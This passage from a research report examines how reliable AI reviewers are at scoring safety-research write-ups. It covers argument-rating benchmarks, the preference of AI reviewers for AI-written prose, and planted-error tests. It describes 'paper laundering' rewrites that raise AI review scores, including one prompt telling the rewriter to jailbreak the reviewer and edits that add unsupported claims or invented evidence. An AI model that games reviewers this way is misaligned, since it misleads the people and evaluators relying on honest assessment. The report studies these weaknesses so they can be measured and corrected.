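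These results don't contradict TASTE, because choosing your own next experiment differs from judging someone else's plan. In TasteVal, a model that guesses badly sees a disappointing result and can try something else, but an AI reviewer gets no such feedback. The results do make it hard to argue that models have poor research judgement in general. Models seem to struggle with judgements that no experiment corrects, which are the ones they would most need to make in a speedup study of fuzzy work.

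### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Safety research also involves the conceptual questions described earlier, such as whether a particular argument for expecting deceptive AI is sound. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues think that people with opposite views on such a question can often agree about whether a specific objection is any good (*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, 2025). For example, someone who accepts utilitarianism and someone who rejects it may both think that infinite populations raise a real problem for it.

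Their dataset, LMCA, contains short texts that take a position and objections to those texts. The topics include AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. Experts rate each objection from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

- *Centrality*: how badly would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false?
- *Strength*: how far does the objection succeed in refuting those claims?
- *Correctness*: what share of what the objection says is true?
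- *Clarity*: can a careful reader pin down what it means?
- *Dead weight*: how much of the text contributes nothing to the argument?
- *Single issue*: does it stick to one point?
- *Overall*: how good is it, all things considered?

Multiplying an objection's centrality by its strength gives the share of the position it refutes. An objection that fully refutes a claim on which half of the position depends has a product of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Raters start from this product and adjust it for insight, clarity and mistakes to get the overall score.

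One position in the dataset is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises seem purely factual, because the first is about what somebody believes and the second is about whether her beliefs are true.

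The first premise only reports a belief, so a person who thinks there are no moral obligations could accept it. The objection that this premise already contains an "ought" is therefore wrong, although it sounds like the standard reply. Three experts gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. A better objection is that the second premise implicitly makes a moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same experts gave this objection 0.95, 1 and 1.

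Claude Opus 4 gave the bad objection an overall score of 0.9. It identified the first premise as only describing a belief, but then concluded that the objection had exposed a well-known fallacy. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much reasoning. An AI reviewer that did this with a safety paper could mark down a sound argument that resembled a famous mistake, or accept a bad one that resembled a famous refutation.

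### Measuring the models' errors on LMCA

Cooper and colleagues score models in two ways. One is *ranking loss*, which is calculated for pairs of objections to the same position. If the model puts the two objections in the same order as the expert, the loss is 0. If it reverses them, the loss is the difference between the expert's two scores, and if it rates them equally, the loss is half that difference. Reversing the two Aunt Dahlia objections would give a loss of up to 1, while reversing two objections that the expert scored 0.45 and 0.43 would give a loss of only 0.02. In the first version of the dataset, from September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had the lowest average loss, 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings.

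Their other measure compares the ratings themselves. Writing Δ for the gap between the model's rating and the expert's, and ignoring its sign, the loss for an objection that the expert finds reasonably clear is:

0.5 × Δ(overall) + 0.2 × Δ(centrality × strength) + 0.1 × Δ(correctness) + 0.1 × Δ(clarity) + 0.05 × Δ(dead weight) + 0.05 × Δ(single issue)

Emery Cooper gave the bad Aunt Dahlia objection 0 for strength, correctness and overall quality, while Opus 4 gave it 0.9, 1 and 0.9. Their other scores were the same, so Opus 4's loss is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73. Opus 4's average loss over the dataset was much lower, at 0.242, and GPT-5's was 0.211.

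These figures are hard to interpret without a second expert for comparison. On the 209 objections that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld rated, Oesterheld's average loss against Cooper's first ratings was 0.139, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5. Two other raters were also closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was. GPT-5 therefore failed the test in premise 1, but by a modest margin, and it is now an old model.

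Like the mean score distance discussed earlier, this measure rewards cautious ratings. Only a few frontier models had a lower average squared error than a reviewer that gave every objection the dataset's average score of about 0.3. The ranking loss avoids this problem, but Cooper and colleagues used it to compare models with several experts on only 52 objections. On those objections, the experts' first ratings had losses of 0.007 to 0.024 against the final average of all their ratings. GPT-5's loss was 0.068, with a margin of error just as large.

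### One main rater

Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 objections in the August 2026 version of LMCA, which respond to 560 positions. Relying mostly on one rater makes the ratings consistent, but a model that scores well may have matched her standards and not those of the field. Most of the other raters also helped to build the dataset, so they may share more of her assumptions than an outside philosopher or safety researcher would.

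Cooper and colleagues tested how much the choice of rater matters. Between four and six people independently rated each of the 52 objections, then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their differences. They were told to change a rating only because of an argument, not because the others disagreed. Most of the initial disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or had different views on how much detail a refutation needs. After the meetings, only three large disagreements remained. On one objection, the raters disagreed about whether its conclusion was true but still agreed closely about its strength, which is the kind of agreement the approach needs.

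The labels may also lean slightly towards the models. Cooper looked for mistakes in her ratings by rechecking the cases where she disagreed most with the best AI judges. This won't reveal blind spots she shares with the models, and it makes her more likely to reconsider ratings that differ from theirs. In the test with 52 objections, though, she felt that most of the benefit came from looking again, not from seeing the models' opinions.

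### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) combines the larger version of LMCA with two other tests. LMCA makes up 60% of the index. Another 20% comes from ACCoRD, which checks whether a model's answers are consistent. For example, a model should never say that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. The last 20% comes from DTBench, which has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which someone can predict what the model will do or the model interacts with copies of itself.

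Random guessing would score 0. The highest-scoring model on 10 August 2026 was Opus 5, with 73.6 ± 2.1. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best achievable score is about 91, because expert ratings are too noisy for any model to match perfectly. For LMCA alone, they estimate a maximum of about 85. Fable 5 already answers 98% of DTBench's questions correctly, so DTBench has almost no room left to measure improvement.

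The announcement doesn't give Opus 5's LMCA score separately, but it must be at least (73.6 − 40) ÷ 0.6 = 56, which is what Opus 5 would need even with perfect scores on the other two tests. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, the LMCA score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the average expert's, multiplied by 100. Opus 5's correlation with the experts is therefore at least about 0.56, compared with a ceiling of about 0.85.

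Scores on the index have been rising roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA to start reaching its ceiling around August 2027. If the trend has continued, models released since August 2026 should be somewhat closer to that ceiling. Cooper and colleagues also report that a model can rate a new objection fairly accurately when given the rubric and a few rated objections to the same position. This could suit a speedup study, where experts might rate a few objections to each write-up and leave the rest to an AI reviewer.

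### Why models do better on arguments

Opus 5 has the highest score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index and 51% on TASTE. Part of the contrast comes from the units, because a correlation of 0.56 is higher than it sounds. If the model's and the experts' ratings both followed bell curves, a model with that correlation would pick the better of two random objections about 69% of the time, compared with about 82% for a model at the ceiling. TASTE uses only pairs with a wide gap in quality, which should be easier. So the difference in performance is real, although TASTE's 92 pairs measure performance much less precisely than LMCA's 1,461 objections.

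The two tasks require different knowledge. A reviewer needs only the text to see what is wrong with the bad Aunt Dahlia objection, but to judge a plan for stopping prompt injection, they have to know what others have tried, guess whether the method will work and decide whether the result would change what anyone does. The researchers who scored the TASTE proposals often disagreed about these things. LMCA's rubric also defines each score in far more detail than TASTE's, so a model has to guess less about the standard to apply.

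TASTE's proposals were also harder for models to tell apart because Opus 4.6 wrote them all in the same format and rejected the ones it rated as weak. The remaining differences in quality are likely to be ones that models have trouble detecting. A speedup study would probably include some write-ups with more obvious faults, and AI reviewers might do better on those than they did on TASTE.

Cooper and colleagues selected the objections in LMCA differently, deliberately adding ones on which their best AI judges disagreed, which makes the dataset harder for models. But the objections written by models are mostly weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. They suspect that a model could do well just by picking up on such differences between human and AI writing. A reviewer that relied on this shortcut would look accurate on LMCA, but in a speedup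 study it would mark down the AI-assisted arm for its prose, whatever the quality of the research.

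## Preference for AI-written text

A reviewer can also be biased in favour of the AI-assisted arm of a speedup study, which could make AI help look better than it is. Several studies have found that AI reviewers give higher scores to papers that a model wrote or rewrote. The higher score isn't always a mistake, though, because AI help may have made the paper better.

### Four reasons for a higher score

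Suppose an AI reviewer gives the average AI-assisted write-up a 7 and the average unassisted one a 6. The extra point could come from:

- *better content*, if AI helped the researchers design a better experiment or catch an error
- *clearer prose*, which any reader would find easier to follow
- *a shared taste for model style*, if language models in general like the way language models write
- *self-preference*, a model's tendency to rate text from itself or its own model family above equally good text from others

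Better content should raise the score. Whoever runs the study should decide, before seeing any scores, whether clearer prose should raise it too. Most review forms cover presentation, but a speedup study may only need to measure the quality of the research. A shared preference for model style and self-preference are both biases.

Researchers can separate these causes with three kinds of experiment. They can have a model rewrite a paper without changing its content, so that better content can't explain a higher score. They can have models from several families judge the same texts, which distinguishes self-preference from a preference shared by all the models. And they can ask human experts to score both versions without telling them which one a model wrote. If the rewrite gains 0.5 points from the AI reviewer and 0.2 from the experts, the prose probably improved, and the other 0.3 points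 are bias.

### A simulated conference

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu et al., 2025) simulated a conference with papers by both people and models. It used 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR and another 100 that DeepSeek models wrote from the same keywords. The models searched the literature, chose an idea and planned an experiment, but instead of running it, they predicted the results and based the paper on those predictions.

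Another system used DeepSeek-R1 for every role in the review process. Three simulated reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 10, read a reply from simulated authors and revised their scores. A simulated area chair then added a rating, and the system accepted papers with an average of at least 6. The system's scores correlated at 0.50 with human scores on 100 real ICLR papers, but that sample excluded borderline papers, which makes agreement easier.

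The AI-written papers scored 6.21 on average and the human ones 5.94. In pairs with the same keywords, the AI-written paper scored higher 66% of the time and lower 26% of the time. Because many scores were close to the acceptance threshold, the small difference in averages led to acceptance rates of 78% for the AI-written papers and 49% for the human ones. The pattern was the same when GPT-4o, Qwen3 or Gemini 2.5 reviewed the papers, so DeepSeek's preference for its own text can't be the only cause.

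To find out whether people agreed with the reviewer, Li and colleagues picked the 15 pairs in which the AI-written paper had the largest lead. Human judges preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI-written one in 33.3%. The reviewer was probably wrong about some of these pairs, but the result is weak evidence about the average paper, because there were only 15 pairs and they were the ones in which the reviewer was most likely to have overrated the AI-written paper.

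A further experiment by Li and colleagues gives better evidence about style. A model polished human papers paragraph by paragraph, changing the wording but not the content. With 40% of the text polished, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This increase is almost as large as the score gap between the human and AI-written papers, so wording alone might explain most of the gap.

It is less clear which features of the wording matter. The AI-written papers were shorter and had a more varied vocabulary: distinct words made up 43% of the text, compared with 26% in human papers. But shorter texts repeat fewer words, so part of this difference comes from length.

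### AI-assisted papers at real conferences

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for the same preference in more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a model had written, and counted a text as AI-assisted if the estimate was above 15%.

Reviewers who used AI at ICLR gave higher scores than other reviewers did, and Sharma and colleagues found that this gap was about 0.10 points larger for AI-assisted papers when they compared reviews of the same paper. That difference could be chance (p = 0.058). Without the same-paper comparison, the difference was 0.38 points, because reviewers who used AI scored AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than other reviewers did and the remaining papers 0.25 points higher.

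One explanation for the apparent preference is that AI-assisted reviews are more lenient toward weak papers in general, and a larger share of the AI-assisted papers were weak. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the papers that a separate human reviewer had rated 3 or lower, but only 2.2% of those rated 8 or higher. One analysis still found a bonus of about half a point for AI-assisted papers of middling quality, but it compared different papers with each other. Comparing reviews of the same paper showed no significant bonus at any level of quality.

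Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o write complete reviews with no human involved. It gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7. It scored AI-assisted ICLR papers 2.25 points higher than human reviewers did, and other papers 1.62 points higher. Among accepted papers, there was no such difference.

A reviewer that gives every paper about the same score will always seem to favour the weaker group. If experts rate a study's AI-written papers 5 and its human-written papers 7, a reviewer that gives every paper 6.5 adds 1.5 points to the first group and takes 0.5 from the second. The reviewer has no preference for AI-written text, but its scores hide a real difference in quality. Researchers therefore can't diagnose a style bias just by comparing how far the AI reviewer's scores exceed the experts' in each group. They also have to compare papers that the experts rated equally.

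### Rewriting the same paper

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, avoid this problem by comparing each paper with a rewritten version of itself. They had an AI reviewer assess 60 random ICLR 2026 submissions. They then gave a model each paper's source file and review and asked it to rewrite the paper in a single attempt, which cost about $0.25 per paper, and had the AI reviewer score the new version. They call this procedure "paper laundering".

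The experiment used four prompts, two models as rewriters (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three as reviewers (the same two and Claude Sonnet 4.5), for a total of 24 combinations. Rewriting raised review scores by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every combination. One of the four prompts told the rewriter to try to jailbreak the reviewer, but the gains did not depend on that prompt.

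The rewriters ran no new experiments. Most of their changes were stylistic, with more cautious words such as "may" and "typically" and more emphatic ones such as "strong" and "robust". Some rewrites also added interpretations that the experiments did not support, so the 0.45 points may include some credit for invented content. The rewriters could also respond directly to the reviewer's complaints.

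*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) controlled the edits more tightly. It used 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for several language-processing conferences. Qwen3.6-35B reviewed each paper and edited it in response, ten times. A separate check blocked any edit that wasn't of a permitted type.

| Instructions to the editor | Score rose | Score fell |
|---|---|---|
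| No edits, paper reviewed again | 27% | 28% |
| Cosmetic changes only | 36% | 22% |
| Prompt adapted from Baumann and colleagues | 31% | 25% |
| Anything that helps, including invented evidence | 36% | 28% |

The first row shows how much scores move by chance. Cosmetic editing raised scores by clearly more than that, but the effect was small. The adapted prompt had no significant effect by Hatzel and colleagues' strict standard. They had removed the prompt's instructions that could lead to more than cosmetic changes, so part of the original gain may have come from non-cosmetic changes. Qwen3.6-35B is also much smaller than GPT-5.4 and may be a worse editor.

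Allowing the editor to invent evidence did not help much either. It mostly added detail about methods and rarely made up results. Hatzel and colleagues suspect that its safety training held it back, or that the additions contradicted other parts of the paper.

### Whether rewriting improves a paper

One objection to these experiments is that the rewritten papers deserve higher scores because they are better written. Baumann and colleagues respond that the rewriting targets the AI reviewer's preferences and adds no scientific substance. That is a good reason not to let such scores decide which papers a conference accepts, but it leaves open whether a human expert would also have scored the new version higher.

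The best evidence for the reply comes from *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its system first searches for a review rubric that predicts a paper's citation count, then repeatedly revises the paper to raise its score on that rubric. The system can't edit tables and is instructed not to change any results. Machine-learning researchers and engineers compared 364 papers with their revised versions, without knowing which was which. Three people judged each pair, and the majority preferred the revision in 79% of cases.

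So careful AI revision can improve a paper in the judgment of human readers, and some of the gain in the other experiments may be deserved. Li and colleagues found the same on a smaller scale. Their human judges thought the revisions had made an improvement on 81 of the 174 criticisms that a change to the text could address.

But a preference doesn't show how much better the new version is. If experts would add 0.1 points for the clearer writing and the AI reviewer adds 0.45, it still has a bias of 0.35 points. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Baumann and colleagues had experts and AI reviewers score the same two versions on the same scale, which measuring the bias would require. Their rewriting systems also differ a lot. The one in *APRES* can try up to 120 revisions and keep the best, so its success with human readers may not carry over to a single rewrite.

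Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, and they found that people and models moved in opposite directions. They had models rewrite 77 paragraphs from papers written before ChatGPT, using two prompts. One prompt asked only for polishing, and the other asked the model to address a peer reviewer's likely concerns. Given the second prompt, recent GPT models added many qualifications that nothing in the paragraph called for.

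Two AI reviewers, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored the rewrites that addressed reviewers' concerns 0.7 to 1.3 points higher out of 10, depending on which model had written them. When another model deleted only the qualifications from these rewrites, the average score fell by 0.82 points. Four PhD students who read GPT-6 Astra's versions rated the ones that addressed reviewers' concerns 5.05 out of 7 for ease of reading, compared with 5.75 for the polished ones.

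Some of the reward was deserved. GPT-6 Astra also withdrew some of the authors' claims, and two people who checked these withdrawals against the full papers thought most were justified. But of the 60 added qualifications they judged, they agreed that only 16 were warranted and that a careful reader would learn nothing new from 36.

The comparison had only four readers, and the AI reviewers saw single paragraphs instead of whole papers. Deleting the qualifications also shortened the text, and scores fell further when more words were cut, so the deletions may have removed some useful content too. Even so, clearer prose can't explain why the AI reviewers preferred text that people found harder to read.

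Human judgement isn't perfectly neutral either. Sharma and colleagues found that people reviewing without AI scored weak AI-assisted papers about a point lower than other weak papers, but found no such difference for strong papers. The weak AI-assisted papers may have been worse, or the reviewers may have recognised the AI style and disliked it. If experts in a speedup study also mark papers down for AI style, the AI reviewer will look more biased than it is.

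### Confident and cautious writing

*Style over Substance* (Macharla Vasu et al.) tests particular features of style using 504 ICLR papers. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in four ways, with instructions to keep the research content the same. Two of the versions differed in how native the English sounded. One had a wider vocabulary and more varied sentences, while the other was plainer but still grammatical.

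The other two versions differed in confidence. The rewriter changed the number of *hedges* (words that express doubt, such as "appears") and *boosters* (words that express certainty, such as "clearly"). The confident version had 0.8 hedges and 3.2 boosters per 1,000 words, and the cautious version had 13.6 hedges and 0.7 boosters. Six AI reviewers then scored each version on its own, from 1 to 10.

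Native-sounding English made no significant difference to any of the six. Confidence made a difference to all of them:

| AI reviewer | Average, confident version | Average, cautious version | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 40% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.7 | 4.5 | 36% | 27% |
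| Gemma 3 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 52% | 9% |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.0 | 7.7 | 36% | 10% |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 55% | 19% |

With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the confident version of 21% of the papers and only the cautious version of 2.8%.

Most of the effect seems to be a penalty for hedging. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions below the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above them. In a follow-up with the three commercial models, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three, while removing boosters affected only Claude's scores. But the cautious versions had about nine times as many hedges as the originals, so differences in hedging between real papers would probably have a smaller effect.

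A hedge may also change the content of a claim. "The detector works on larger models" and "the detector appears to work on larger models" are different claims, and a reviewer might reasonably give more credit to the first if the evidence supports it. Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the rewriter to keep the scope and evidence of each claim the same, and the rewrites stayed close to the originals on automatic checks. The cautious versions did worst on the check for factual consistency, scoring 0.895, while the other three kinds of rewrite scored at least 0.96. Their score rose to 0.935 when the researchers removed hedging and boosting expressions.

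These results seem to contradict those of Liao and colleagues, whose AI reviewers rewarded caution, probably because the two studies changed different things. Scattering "appears" and "tends to" through a paper makes all of it sound uncertain. The qualifications that GPT-6 Astra added were mostly explicit statements of what the results do not establish, which a reviewer can take as a sign of rigour. Nobody has tested both kinds of caution on the same papers.

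If this is right, the bias in a speedup study could depend on which model the participants use. When asked to prepare a paragraph for peer review, GPT-6 Astra added far more of these statements than Claude Opus 5.5, which added almost none.

### Self-preference

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models rate their own summaries above those written by people and other models, and linked this to the models' ability to recognise their own text. Later work suggests the effect is smaller and less consistent. According to the literature review in Żatuchin's *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), one 2026 study found that only about half of the earlier cases of self-preference survived a stricter statistical test, and another found that, of 20 models tested on pairs of texts of equal quality, eight favoured their own text and nine disfavoured it.

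It takes a crossed design, in which several models both write and judge, to separate self-preference from a shared taste. Suppose a GPT reviewer gives GPT's text a 7 and Claude's a 6, while a Claude reviewer gives GPT's text a 6.5 and Claude's a 6. The GPT reviewer seems to prefer its own text by a full point, but the Claude reviewer also likes GPT's text better. To remove what they have in common, we can calculate:

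own-model premium = average score for own text − average score for other models' text

Here that is (7 + 6) ÷ 2 − (6 + 6.5) ÷ 2 = 0.25. Because each model appears equally often as writer and judge, it doesn't matter if one writes better or another scores more generously.

Żatuchin applied this calculation to a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five models chose between human and AI-written descriptions of the same item. For paper abstracts, the models preferred AI-written versions but showed no sign of preferring their own. They chose the AI-written version 60.5% of the time when it was their own and 61.5% of the time when another model had written it, a premium of −1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −4.6 to +2.7).

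All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and choosing between two abstracts is much simpler than scoring a paper. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. The paper declares this as a competing interest, but the calculation uses public data that anyone can check.

Newer tests on whole papers are less direct. In a rewriting experiment, Baumann and colleagues found that GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which the researchers consider consistent with self-preference. But both rewriters were GPT models, so we can't tell whether the GPT reviewers favor GPT's prose or just respond more strongly to any rewriting.

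The results of Macharla Vasu and colleagues are weak evidence against self-preference. Claude wrote all of the rewritten versions, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not score the confident versions significantly above the originals, whereas GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 did. The evidence is weak because Claude left more than half of the sentences unchanged and some authors had probably used AI on the originals.

Models from the same family may also favour each other's text. Żatuchin cites two 2026 studies that found advantages of roughly 3 to 12 percentage points for text from a related model, although neither was about research papers. A speedup study can reduce this risk by using an AI reviewer from a different family than its participants' models. This would not reduce a preference for AI prose that models share across families, and neither would using a panel of different models.

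Labels that say who wrote a text can also influence a reviewer. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites an experiment in which models preferred answers labelled as written by a human or an expert to answers labelled as written by a model. Many papers now include a statement about how the authors used AI, so a speedup study should remove these statements before reviewers score the write-ups.

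### Papers about risks

Li and colleagues also found signs that AI reviewers give lower scores to papers on critical topics. In their simulation, authors could revise and resubmit rejected papers. Every AI-written paper was accepted after at most two revisions, but 5% of the human papers had still not been accepted after five. The low-scoring human papers were disproportionately about subjects such as bias, risk, attacks on models and limitations. Human papers with more negative keywords in the abstract tended to score lower. AI-written papers kept a positive tone throughout, and those with more negative keywords scored higher.

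This is only a correlation, and papers on these topics may differ from the rest in other ways. The reviewer may also have been right about the papers it kept rejecting. Human reviewers at ICLR had given them scores of around 5 out of 10, and ICLR accepted only one.

Li and colleagues did not test safety papers, so any consequences for safety research are inferred. Many safety papers report that something is dangerous or doesn't work, for example that a model hides its reasoning or that a popular safeguard fails against a simple attack. If AI reviewers are biased against such findings, they would rank a careful demonstration that a lie detector fails below an equally careful proposal for a new one. That would count against premise 1, because the demonstration may be more useful to anyone about to rely on the detector.

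The dislike would not necessarily favour either arm. If all the participants study the same kind of risk, both arms would lose the same number of points. But the arms would differ if AI help changed how people present their findings. An unassisted researcher might write that "the detector misses a quarter of all lies", while a model might turn the same result into "an opportunity to make detectors more robust". The keyword results suggest that the second version could score higher.

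Researchers could test this with the method that Macharla Vasu and colleagues used to study confidence. They would take a set of safety papers and write two versions of each, with the same experiments and numbers, presenting the result as a failure in one and as progress in the other. If AI reviewers preferred the positive versions and blinded safety researchers did not, a speedup study would have to correct for the difference.

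## Errors that AI reviewers miss

An AI-assisted write-up can also get a higher score than it deserves because the reviewer overlooks a mistake in it. Suppose a paper reports that a detector catches 95% of a language model's lies. It might have any of these problems:

- The abstract says 95% but the results table says 59%. This is a slip, and anyone who compares the two numbers will find it.
- The lies came from a small model, and experts disagree about whether the result would carry over to a larger one. This is a debatable judgement, so a reviewer who accepts it hasn't missed an error.
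- The researchers used one prompt template for lies and another for truthful answers, so the detector may have learned to tell the templates apart. The paper presents the templates as a way to keep the data consistent.

The template problem is a *persuasive error*, a mistake that looks sound to a reviewer because of how the research is presented. Experts would agree that it is a mistake once someone pointed it out, but a reader could easily take it for good practice. Whether an error is persuasive depends on the reader, since someone who has built lie detectors might check the templates first.

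### Planting errors in a sound paper

Nobody has a complete list of the errors in ordinary papers, so researchers plant their own. They take a paper they assume to be sound, change a few sentences so that a central claim no longer holds, and count how many reviewers report the flaw. If reviewers also score the original, the researchers can calculate how much the flaw costs:

score drop = average score of the originals − average score of the flawed copies

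Detecting a flaw and lowering the score are separate results. A reviewer may mention the two templates in passing and still give the paper an 8. A speedup study depends on the score drop. Let *D* be the points that experts would deduct for a flaw and *A* the average deduction by the AI reviewer. If the flaw occurs in a share *p* of the assisted write-ups and a share *q* of the unassisted ones, then:

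unearned points for the assisted arm = (D − A) × (p − q)

Suppose a flaw should lower a write-up's score by 3 points, but the reviewer deducts only 1. If the flaw appears in 30% of assisted write-ups and 10% of unassisted ones, the assisted arm gains an average of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 points relative to the unassisted arm. The bias is zero if the flaw is equally common in both arms and the reviewer misses it equally often in each.

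Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, favours testing reviewers with planted errors because people are poor judges of reviews. He describes an experiment on this in the slides for a NeurIPS conference session, *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025). People gave the original reviews an average score of 3.73 out of 7, and gave 4.29 to versions that the researchers had padded without adding useful information.

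For their own test, Shah and his colleagues wrote a paper and made three flawed variants of it, each with one major error in a claimed key contribution, always in the main text. With the programme chairs' agreement, they put the variants through the review process of a leading AI conference. The variants received 79 human reviews, and the team checked whether any of them questioned the flawed part. One error was blatant and another less apparent, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2025).

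GPT-4 consistently found one of the three errors, sometimes found a second when the researchers steered it, and never found the third. Shah warns that the results may not generalise, since all three variants came from one paper, and GPT-4 is now a very old model. But an error that a reviewer misses every time counts against premise 3.

The prompt also affects how well AI reviewers find errors. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of 713 planted errors that each invalidate a key claim, cites an earlier test by Liu and Shah on 13 short papers. GPT-4 did worse when asked to review a paper than when asked to look for errors. A speedup study could therefore have its AI reviewer check for errors before it gives a score.

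### Clinical trials

Current models do much better on some kinds of error. In October 2026, Brian and colleagues posted a preprint that repeats a 2008 experiment on medical reviewers. In the original, 607 people reviewed three clinical trial reports without knowing that the reports contained planted errors, such as a faulty procedure for assigning patients at random. The reviewers found about 27% of the errors. The 15 language models in the new study found between 53% and 96%, according to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score.

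The models could have learned about the 2008 experiment in training. The researchers therefore added randomised trials published in 2026 that contained the same 14 types of error (Гоменюк, 2026, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, a Russian news report). Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors in the newer trials, so memory is unlikely to explain its result.

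Fable 5 and Opus 5 graded the reviews without being told who wrote them. Both come from the same company as the winner, but they used a fixed answer key, which leaves less room for favouritism than asking them which review is better.

The result is strong evidence that models can catch standard methodological faults and that ordinary human reviewers miss most of them. It is weaker evidence about persuasive errors in safety research. The faults included biased assignment to groups, poor validation of a treatment's effect and problems with ethical approval, and medicine has settled rules for all three. Li agrees that AI is good at spotting errors but thinks the experiment has little in common with ordinary peer review in the life sciences.

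Detection rates should also be reported with a count of false alarms, because a reviewer that made the same 14 complaints about every trial would find every planted error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) therefore has its AI reviewers read clean papers too. The paper covers only errors that can be located and verified, such as a wrong calculation or a citation that doesn't support the claim. It leaves out missing controls and questions of interpretation because they usually have no agreed answer, but much of what can go wrong in a safety paper falls into those two groups.

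Errors made by deleting text from a paper are harder for AI reviewers to find than errors made by changing it. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set of errors was so basic that the models found them at once, and the benchmark's developers had to cut passages from the papers to make errors that were difficult enough. A reviewer can catch a false number by comparing it with the rest of the paper, but it can notice a missing control experiment only if it knows there should have been one.

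### Machine-learning papers

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, leaving the evidence against them in each paper. One edit changed a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in one place but not in the results. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed every paper three times per condition. They caught 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when instructed to cross-check claims against the results, tables and figures.

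With the ordinary prompt, neither model caught a reversed trend, such as a claim that "accuracy degrades with depth" in a paper whose tables showed an improvement. Premise 3 therefore fails for these two reviewers. Both models are old, though, so their detection rates are weak evidence of what Opus 5.5 would catch.

Giving the models the papers' figures raised the scores they gave unaltered papers by 0.1 to 0.9 points. It also lowered the share of planted errors they caught, from 11% to 6% for Qwen and from 18% to 14% for Pixtral. Alharbi did not compare a paper's scores with and without its planted errors, so it is unknown how much the errors lowered the scores.

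Newer models can find mistakes that human reviewers missed. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a GPT-5-based checker that found objective mistakes in published AI papers and proposed a correct fix for 75.8% of them. However, *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026), which planted errors in strong conference papers, found large differences in how well leading models detected them.

Faulty reasoning seems to be harder to catch than a careless mistake. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), Dycke and Gurevych altered the research logic of nearly 150 papers so that the conclusions no longer followed from the evidence, then tested whether automatic reviews reflected the change. They report that the reviewers failed to detect the faulty reasoning. The reviewers they tested predate the current models.

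*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of persuasive errors. It turns experiments from prominent machine-learning papers into proposals of about 1,000 words, then pairs each with a second version that has one added methodological flaw. The edit typically changes only 2% of the text. The most common flaw, in 20.5% of cases, is a confounded comparison like the one with the two templates, where something else changes along with the thing being tested. Another kind of edit removes the situation in which a method would be useful. In safety research, that might mean testing a monitor on a model that never misbehaves.

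The models had to choose the sounder version from each of 1,858 pairs, in both orders. Opus 5 was right both times on 77.9% of the pairs. The accuracy figures also imply how often a model was right in only one order:

| | Right in both orders | Right in one order | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 78% | about 18% | about 4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 43% | about 46% | about 11% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% | 25% |

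When Opus 5 failed, it usually failed in only one order. This is more favorable to premise 3 than Alharbi's results, because errors that depend on the order can partly cancel out when a reviewer reads the work more than once. In 92% of the cases where Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation for the right answer identified the planted flaw.

The 77.9% is hard to translate into a detection rate for ordinary reviews. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that were easy for some of the models, and human validators judged only about 86% of the rest to be valid, so the figure probably understates what Opus 5 can do. But the comparison also made the task easier, since the model could see where the two versions differed. In a speedup study, a reviewer sees only the flawed write-up and has to find the problem passage in it.

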